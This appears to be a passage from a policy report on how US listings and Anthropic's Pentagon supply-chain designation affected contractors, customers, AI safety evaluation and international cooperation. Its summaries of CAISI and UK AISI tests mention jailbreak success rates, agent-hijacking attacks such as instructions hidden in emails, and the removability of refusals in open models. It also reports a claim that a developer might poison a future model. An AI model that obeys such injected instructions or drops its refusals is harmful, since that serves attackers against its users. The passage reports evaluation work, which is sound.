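The Pentagon could also enforce the ban even without legal authority for it. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could stop signing contracts with companies that kept buying from Anthropic. A company that lost a bid might never learn why, and so would have nothing to challenge in court.

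Suppose, to use invented figures, that a contractor makes $50 million a year in profit from the Pentagon and that Claude saves it $500,000 a year compared with the next best model. The contractor does better to drop Claude if it sees more than a 1 per cent chance of losing the Pentagon's business by keeping Claude. A lawyer can tell the contractor that the ban is void, but probably can't promise that officials will ignore what Hegseth wrote. Some law firms advised caution. Two alerts that Anthropic gave the court urged government contractors to check their "Anthropic exposure" and prepare alternatives.

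Contractors also had a practical reason to do more than the letters required. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave them 180 days to confirm in writing that they had removed Anthropic's products from their Pentagon work. According to TechNet, its members had to start within days or weeks, because contracting officers could demand confirmation under each contract. Many could not tell which lines of their existing code Claude had helped to write. Some expected replacing Claude to take at least six months.

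A contractor that must certify one project may find it easier to ban Claude company-wide than to prove that nobody used it on that project. This is over-compliance, because the letters don't cover the company's other work, but the contractor may be more worried about signing a false statement than about offending Hegseth. Clearer wording would help this contractor, but one that feared quiet retaliation would still avoid Claude.

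### Who stayed and who left

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept selling Claude outside defence work, as the letters allowed. They also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military. They were in a strong position to ignore the post. All three have large legal departments, Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, and the Pentagon would have found it hard to replace three of its main cloud suppliers at once.

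Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, followed the order. It makes most of its sales to the US government, so it had far more to lose from offending the Pentagon than from changing its AI supplier.

| Bystander | What it did | Did the letters require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Kept selling Claude outside defence work | They stayed within the letters |
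| Lockheed Martin | Followed Hegseth's order | Yes for Pentagon contracts, no for other work |
| A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | Replaced Claude with a competitor for that contract | No, but Trump's post covered the agency |
| Three customers with government contracts | Ended their Anthropic contracts, or received government instructions to do so | Unclear |
| More than 100 business customers | Asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them | No |

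Other customers reduced their contracts, asked to end them early, or demanded the right to cancel at any time, and some specifically mentioned the government's measures. According to the March order, many large companies indicated that it was not worth being seen to choose Anthropic over its competitors. These companies look most like over-compliers, because the letters did not restrict being seen with Anthropic.

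The partner that served the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a weaker example. The FDA's parent department had told staff that it would disable Claude, so the partner was responding to its own customer. The three customers that ended contracts may also have had little choice.

The hundred or so inquiries are hard to judge without knowing how many business customers Anthropic had. Anthropic described them as full of "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", but it is sensible for customers to ask whether a supplier is still safe to buy from after a post like Hegseth's, and those who ask may well stay.

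Smaller companies had more trouble working out what the rules meant. A group representing small developers told the court that its members did not know whether they could still use free software libraries that Claude had partly written. TechNet's members wondered whether a cloud platform could host Claude for customers with no link to the government, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already doing so. The decisions of these three companies, the largest hosts, may have reassured smaller hosts, but smaller hosts could not assume that the Pentagon would treat them the same way.

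In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. Cloud companies could not keep reselling models that the developer had withdrawn, so the episode is little help in judging how cautious those companies are.

### How much money was at stake

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated in March that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of 2026 revenue, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's measures.

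| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "Several hundred million dollars" | Annual revenue that Anthropic had expected from the public sector in 2026 |
| More than $180 million | Three deals that collapsed when they were close to signing |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Deals that customers delayed |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Lost 2026 revenue on the narrowest reading |
| Billions of dollars | Lost 2026 revenue on the widest reading |
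| 50 to 100 per cent | Share of revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-linked customers that Anthropic would lose on the widest reading |

The low estimate is about the size of Anthropic's whole expected public-sector business. That business was too small to account for a loss of billions, so most of the high estimate must come from private companies that would stop buying Claude for their own use. The difference between the two estimates is roughly the loss Anthropic feared from those companies. The 100 per cent figure applies only to customers linked to the Pentagon, not to Anthropic's total revenue.

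The deal figures should not be added together. The $180 million covers deals customers abandoned, while the hundreds of millions cover deals they postponed and might still have signed. A deal's value may also span several years, whereas Rao's estimates are for 2026 alone.

These figures come from Anthropic, which needed to show serious harm to get an injunction. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin treated the customer inquiries as undisputed, along with the facts that defence contractors had begun to reassess their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it. She called the 50 to 100 per cent forecast "unrebutted" because the government offered no evidence against it, but nobody had tested its accuracy.

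### The California judgment

Judge Lin blocked the two posts and the section 3252 letter on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also held that Anthropic was not the kind of "adversary" section 3252 targets.

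The official justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could tamper with an update, and that only its public disagreement set Anthropic apart. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal.

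For other companies, the most important part of the judgment is about Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Judge Lin called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but argued that the post announcing it was not a final decision that a court could review. She disagreed, because Hegseth had declared the ban final and effective immediately, and companies had good reason to believe him. If courts could review only orders that officials had the power to make, an official could frighten companies with an unlawful order and then avoid review by admitting it was unlawful.

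Judge Lin relied on a ruling issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, but it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure. Judge Lin went further and set aside Anthropic's designation because she had found errors of substance as well as procedure.

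The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Her judgment leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty facing a military whose supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another AI supplier, but it doesn't explain why a boot maker should have to stop using the company's chatbot.

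### The appeals court's decision

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 letter separately, in the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. They did not mention harm to other companies in that comparison, although the trade associations had already filed a brief about that harm.

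On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not gone beyond the statute or the Constitution. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The outcome depended on whether a supplier must have bad intentions to be a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 covers a person who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the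 motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A supplier that limits how the Pentagon can use its product could therefore count as a risk even if it is open about the limits and has honest reasons for them.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress meant it for "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can and will enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her and was one of the groups that joined TechNet's brief.

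The two courts applied different statutes, and only section 3252 requires an "adversary", so they could reach different results about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk without contradicting each other. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since one court found the designation to be illegal retaliation and the other found no constitutional violation on a very similar record.

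Contractors may do ordinary business with Anthropic, but they must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The designation that remains in effect may cover the tools they use to write code.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. The same panel upheld that decision too.

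The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A contractor that decides now to rebuild a product without Claude could find in a few months that the work was unnecessary.

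### Did the losses happen?

The government argued that Anthropic had not really suffered, citing reports of its revenue growth in April and June. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked the widest measures. Rao's high estimate assumed that those measures would stay in force, so the company's actual revenue cannot show whether he was right.

Total revenue growth is also a poor test because a fast-growing company can lose a whole group of customers and still grow. Suppose a company's ordinary revenue doubles from $10 billion while its revenue from defence-linked customers halves from $1 billion. Its total still rises from $11 billion to $20.5 billion. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the injunction had been protecting it for almost eight months, so neither its sales nor its share price could reflect what a full ban would have done.

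The low estimate is easier to test because the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, but the evidence conflicts. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using it as a subcontractor. But the government told Judge Lin during the summer that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Both statements could be true if the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts while other agencies, which the injunction covered, kept theirs.

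The best direct evidence comes from the 27 days between the posts and the injunction. Anthropic lost three deals worth more than $180 million in that time, even though the formal letters did not apply to most of its customers. That is a large loss compared with the several hundred million dollars a year it had expected from the public sector. However, the public record does not show whether the three customers were defence contractors, so the letters may have fully justified ending the deals.

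The injunction could help to separate customers' motives, much as the suspension of the affiliates rule could for sellers. Customers that feared only the ban should have come back, while those that feared losing favour with the Pentagon would have stayed away. Judge Lin's August judgment does not include a count of returning customers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could test this better by comparing Claude use among their defence-contractor customers with use among similar companies that have no Pentagon business.

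### Speech about AI safety

The dispute was about whether Claude was safe to use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had argued its case in public. Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that the designation was meant to make an example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors.

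To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the measures would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, but not that anyone had stopped speaking. The government did not dispute this part of the claim. Unlike the plaintiffs in the 1972 case about Army surveillance, Anthropic could point to official measures aimed directly at it.

There is little direct evidence that others fell silent. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions by people who were willing to speak up, and anyone who had decided to keep quiet was unlikely to file a brief.

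Anthropic kept publishing and giving its views, as the government pointed out. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed there in a personal capacity, and the technology companies filed through their associations. Companies often file through associations to share costs, so this is only weak evidence of fear.

The two rulings also give companies different reasons to keep quiet. According to Judge Lin, the government punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, so a supplier with similar limits might have avoided trouble by negotiating in private. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier's limits can make it a risk even if it never mentions them. A company that wants to keep selling to the Pentagon could therefore drop its limits, and it would then have little reason to explain publicly why such limits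 are needed.

Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop a company criticising the President. The lawyer was "reticent" to answer yes or no.

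## Does withdrawal by bystanders help or harm the oversight of AI safety?

Withdrawal has probably affected AI safety less than its supporters hope or its critics fear. Regulators, evaluators, hosts and researchers oversee AI safety by testing, monitoring or constraining AI systems that might be dangerous. Much of this work has continued on Chinese open-weight models despite the listings, because American and British officials can download them. Work that needs a developer's help, such as testing a model before its release, is most at risk, but there is little public evidence of how much of it outsiders have lost.

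### The case that withdrawal helps

No American or European regulator can order a laboratory in Beijing to delay a model or admit inspectors, and if the laboratory publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. People who favour restrictions therefore see the computing power needed for training as the best point of control. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems have "formidable capabilities". On this view, a host that turns away a doubtful customer delays the next dangerous model, even if the sale would have been legal.

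Supporters also value the information that nervous companies gather. BIS has a few hundred staff and cannot visit every data centre that holds American chips. A seller that fears a fine will ask who owns its customer and where the servers are going, and it pays for those checks itself. Some caution beyond what the law requires therefore extends the agency's reach at little expense to it.

### The case that it harms

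Critics reply that a laboratory that loses its host will keep training with another, probably a Chinese one, much as listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. Officials in Washington can question a Malaysian data centre through its government, its lenders or Nvidia, but they have no such influence over a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The critics also worry that an evaluator who fears losing a grant may avoid a listed developer altogether, even for work the law permits. They add that a company that signed an international safety pledge to win foreign customers has less reason to keep it once those customers have gone, and that if a government punishes a developer for the safety limits it sets, other developers may drop theirs.

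*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Several said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing.

### Testing a model without asking its developer

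At least one evaluator has studied a listed developer's model, despite the fear that evaluators will avoid such developers. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published a 21-page study of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The department had listed Zhipu eighteen months earlier.

CAISI did not need Zhipu's cooperation to test GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They used the compressed version that Zhipu seems to offer its users, with the settings Zhipu recommends, and first reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check their setup. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

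CAISI has examined unlisted developers in the same way. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and later that year it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was the exception, which CAISI and UK AISI tested together before Moonshot had published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

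| Model | Report | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), the most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
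| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier. Never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

The eight-month figure comes from a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that:

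*Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. Outside testing can therefore correct a developer's account of its own model, and a listing does not prevent this if the weights are public.

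CAISI, the tester, is not a neutral party, however. When its first DeepSeek study appeared, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it proved that "American AI dominates". But some of CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 favour Zhipu, which is a reason to take the rest seriously. None of 31 publicly known attacks, such as hiding instructions in an email, hijacked the model when it worked as an agent. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, though still far more than the American models.

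This testing depended on Hugging Face's decision to keep Zhipu's models. If Hugging Face had removed every listed developer's models, officials could have found copies elsewhere, but would have had to check that nobody had altered them.

### What such tests miss

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July. If the tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the weights would already have been public for three weeks. Only a test before release could have prevented that, and outsiders cannot run one unless the developer gives them access.

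The study of Kimi K3 gives some idea of how much access to a model's weights matters. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model, they ran only a selection of cyberattack tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights, so it could also test that model's software engineering, science, mathematics, resistance to hijacking and refusals.

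Even when officials have the weights, they test the model rather than the service its developer provides. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any extra filters that Zhipu may apply to its own users. It also left the model's built-in refusals in place, although anyone who runs an open model can remove them, so it treats its misuse results as a lower bound on what a determined user could get.

Outsiders also cannot tell from a model's weights what went wrong during training, whether the company is using a more capable model internally, or whether an engineer who raises an alarm will keep her job. They learn these things by asking. CAISI notes that Zhipu published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its safeguards.

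Chinese models may not stay open, either. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, but Graylin cites press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable ones. Alibaba already keeps some models closed for business reasons. If more developers did the same, foreign evaluators would need their consent to test the models, and a habit of avoiding listed companies could harm oversight much more than it does now.

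### Does less computing power make developers safer?

Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones and that adapting models to them took a lot of engineering time. Advocates of restriction say these are "precisely the intended effects". CAISI's estimates also show a gap, though a shorter one in hacking, which worries governments. It judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a Claude model that Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

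Withdrawal by cautious bystanders explains little of the gap. The main chip controls cover all of China, and DeepSeek, which BIS has not listed, is behind too. Graylin also reports that Chinese laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware, through partners outside China. So enough hosts were still willing to serve them in July 2026. The November rule on remote access may change that.

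If those hosts do leave, the laboratories will probably shift more work to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Training would be slower, as supporters of restriction want, and foreign officials would lose sight of it, as critics fear. How much that lost visibility matters depends on whether anyone was using it to assess safety. The known inquiries, such as the one into Megaspeed, were about where chips had gone, not what a model could do. Overseas hosts could provide safety information, but so far they have provided little.

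Better customer checks have a similar limitation. A host that traces ownership can tell that a customer belongs to a Chinese group, but not whether the customer is training a shopping assistant or a model that finds software flaws. The official grounds for the AI listings are repression, military research and smuggling, not unsafe AI. A developer cannot expect to get off the list by improving its safety testing, so a listing gives it no direct reason to do so. The United States may be able to bargain with removal from such lists, since this was the request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts.

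The laboratories' claim that scarce chips lead to weak safety testing is plausible, but they have an obvious interest in making it. If computing power were the main constraint, companies with plenty of it should have much better safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, allows a rough check. The American developer xAI has some of the world's largest computing clusters and got an F. Mistral, a French company under no American chip restrictions, also got an F and came last.

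Extra chips would let Chinese developers do more safety testing but would not make them want to, and the chips might also go into bigger models. Graylin found that these developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, and that the risk of losing control of an AI system is largely absent from their priorities.

### What Zhipu did about its safety promises

Zhipu was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and Republic of Korea governments asked each signatory to publish a safety framework about severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, less than a month before the deadline.

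At first Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. If a listing discourages companies from keeping international promises, Zhipu is the case where that effect should be visible.

Zhipu did not publish the framework. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that the company still had none sixteen months after the deadline. According to the December 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, Zhipu had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning risks to humanity as a whole. Seven months later, the reviewers gave it an F in that area.

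The listing is a poor explanation for Zhipu's failure to fulfil the commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them, and by then the signatories included companies that BIS had not listed. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Zhipu also kept sharing some information with foreigners after its listing. It answered the institute's 2026 survey, which had 34 questions on matters such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. No other Chinese company answered it, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers.

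The table compares Zhipu with two developers that were not on any of the American lists when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the highest in July 2026 was Anthropic's 2.66. The July 2025 scores come from the summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the December scores come from the winter edition.

| | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
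|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Entity List, January 2025 | None | Pentagon's list, June 2026, just after the evidence closed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Chinese industry pledge, December 2024 | Signed | Signed, but absent from the second round in 2025 | Signed |
| Full safety framework by June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Safety score, July 2025 | 0.62 | 0.37 | Not graded |
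| Safety score, December 2025 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Safety score, July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 2026 survey | Answered | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| CAISI tests | GLM-5.2, full range | Four models, 2025 and 2026 | Qwen3-Next, for censorship |

Zhipu, the listed company, did no worse than the unlisted ones and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek each time. The scores cannot show whether Zhipu would have done better without the listing. Only the institute's first index, in December 2024, came out before the listing, and it gave Zhipu a D but did not grade DeepSeek, so nobody can compare how the two companies' scores changed. The institute also changes some of its questions between editions, which makes small changes in score hard to interpret.

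Zhipu's case is even weaker evidence about the effects of withdrawal than about the effects of listing, because Hugging Face, Amazon and other hosts kept carrying its models, and it raised money from investors in Hong Kong in January 2026. It still had foreign customers to impress. A company whose foreign partners had all left might behave quite differently, but none of these three companies was in that position.

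An unlisted developer such as Moonshot may act on safety for its own reasons. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want its open weights to advance AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The British and American institutes had published their results on Moonshot's previous model three months earlier, and China had just proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. These events may or may not have influenced Moonshot's decision.

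### Commitments made at home

A listing does not keep a company out of Chinese safety schemes. The first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* included Megvii, which BIS had listed in 2019, alongside Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu. The pledge covers researching the safety of AI agents and sharing the findings with the public.

Foreign observers disagree about how much it is worth. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating it as evidence that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. One reason is that the Chinese word for safety also means security, which for officials often includes control of information. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators used the word in that sense.

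Chinese evaluators do test listed developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports that a research institute under the industry ministry assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise extreme risks and malicious users, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform. *AI Safety in China* reports that, in the platform's results for early 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

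If foreign evaluators withdrew, these Chinese evaluators would still test listed models for banned content and, to some extent, for misuse, but fewer people would be looking for the dangers that worry foreign governments most. This is an inference from what each side now tests, since foreign evaluators have not left.

### The Beijing Academy and international dialogues

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence played a larger part than Zhipu in international discussions of safety. In March 2024 it helped convene a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. BIS listed the academy a year later.

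The academy remained involved in AI safety after the listing. In June 2025, about ten weeks after it was listed, its annual conference included a talk by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. The academy also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association began work in February 2025, a month before the listing.

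A conference talk and a membership do not show that the academy kept its earlier role. Fear would have the most effect on the more private dialogues, and nobody publishes a list of the scientists who declined an invitation. The American researchers who told The Wire China that they hesitate to give talks at Chinese universities would presumably hesitate about a listed institute too.

China and the United States have kept talking, and Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that they had launched an official dialogue on AI. Its progress may depend more on how each government is organised than on listings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating advanced models, and that in both countries the people who can test models often lack the authority to act on the results.

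### Which joint safety work does a listing endanger?

China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They note that scientists are often told to check partners against sanctions lists, but that these checks reveal little about the risk of a particular piece of research. They propose asking whether joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or let a partner do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

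Bucknall and colleagues apply these to four areas and conclude that shared protocols and verification are easier to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not examine listings. The last column of the table is an inference from the export rules as they apply to an American scientist whose partner is on the Entity List.

| Area | Example | Bucknall and colleagues' view | What the listing adds |
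|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Easier | Almost nothing, if the drafts are for publication |
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Easier | Little for published methods. Advanced chip designs already need a licence for any Chinese partner |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software, or a joint computing cluster | Harder | Nothing for open-source software. A licence for servers or closed software |
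| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Harder | Nothing for public tests. Probably a licence for private test sets and methods |

The most sensitive material, such as the design of an advanced chip, would need a licence whether or not BIS had listed the partner. Published material needs none in either case. The listing therefore matters mainly for unpublished but fairly harmless items. For example, an American university could lend an unlisted Chinese laboratory an ordinary server to run a safety test, but would need a licence to lend the same machine to the Beijing Academy.

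Private test sets are the most awkward case. Evaluators keep some questions secret, as CAISI does with several of its own benchmarks, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. An evaluator who wanted Zhipu to test a model before release might have to hand over some of those questions, or send advice on how to get the best performance out of the model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such advice can improve a model. Telling early language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. In this case the licence requirement restricts transfers that carry a real risk, and a government could reasonably want to review them first.

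A British evaluator would have more freedom than an American one, because test software written in Britain with little American content is mostly outside the export rules. If American evaluators avoided a listed developer, British ones could take over some of the work, unless they became equally nervous.

Excessive caution could do the most harm in verification, which covers methods for checking a claim, such as whether a country has kept to an agreed limit on training runs, without having to trust the country that made it. Bucknall and colleagues recall that American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped make arms control agreements possible. Most of the equivalent work on AI is still at the stage of published research, which a listing does not restrict. A university lawyer who advises against a project because the partner is on the list would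 therefore be stopping some of the safest and most useful joint work available.

### When the listing follows from a developer's own limits

After Anthropic's designation, other suppliers might drop their own limits on military use to avoid the same treatment. Outside testing would not reveal this, because those limits are in contracts and policies rather than in model weights.

Companies had begun to relax their rules before the designation. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses at some point and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. All four also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development on their own if their models neared a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might carry on. Defence contracts and competition would explain both changes without any fear of designation, and Anthropic,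 the only company the government punished, did not give way.

Customers who left Anthropic as a precaution may have had a more direct effect. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the nine companies in the July index, although reviewers criticised its military work, so any customer that switched from Claude to another company in the index moved to a developer with a lower safety score. The difference was small for customers that chose OpenAI, which scored 2.28 to Anthropic's 2.66, and the scores measure a company's practices, not how safe its product is in a particular office. But if enough customers reacted to a designation this way, they would reward developers for being acceptable to the Pentagon rather than for being careful.

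## Can listings be written so that bystanders do not over-react?

Officials can partly prevent companies from over-reacting to a listing, and have written several permissions to do so. These seem to work best when a company can use them without first finding out who it is dealing with. BIS took four years and three rules to write such a permission for the engineers who set technical standards. Temporary licences, and licences that leave all the checking to the company, have helped less.

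### Huawei's temporary licence

Four days after Huawei's listing took effect in May 2019, BIS issued a licence that anyone could use for 90 days without applying. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies go on doing four things with Huawei and its 68 listed affiliates:

- keeping existing networks and equipment running, under contracts signed by 16 May
- supporting Huawei phones that were already on sale, including with software updates
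- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies

An exporter had to certify in writing that its shipment qualified for the licence and keep the statement on file. The licence restored only the rules that had applied before the listing, so anything that had needed a licence in early May still needed one.

BIS extended the licence five times. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) said of the November 2019 extension that phone companies in remote parts of the United States needed the licence to keep serving their customers. BIS later said the goal had been to give companies time to find other suppliers. The licence was therefore meant to make withdrawal orderly rather than prevent it. Lerude, an editor at *Microwave Journal*, noted that it offered nothing to American component makers, except perhaps for repairs.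 It is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that nearly half of Huawei's American suppliers stayed.

The licence did not stop the over-reaction at IEEE either. It named IEEE as an example of a recognised standards body, but IEEE still barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers. The clause authorising work on 5G may have made things worse, because a lawyer who read it could reasonably conclude that work on Wi-Fi, or peer review, needed authorisation too. BIS dropped the clause in August 2019 because it thought existing rules already allowed the work. It also posted an advisory opinion on what counted as published material, then withdrew it.

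The licence expired on 13 August 2020. Engadget reported that Google could no longer lawfully send updates to Huawei, and that Google had said the licence was key to delivering them. Huawei told Android Authority (2020) that the change would have "no impact" on existing phones.

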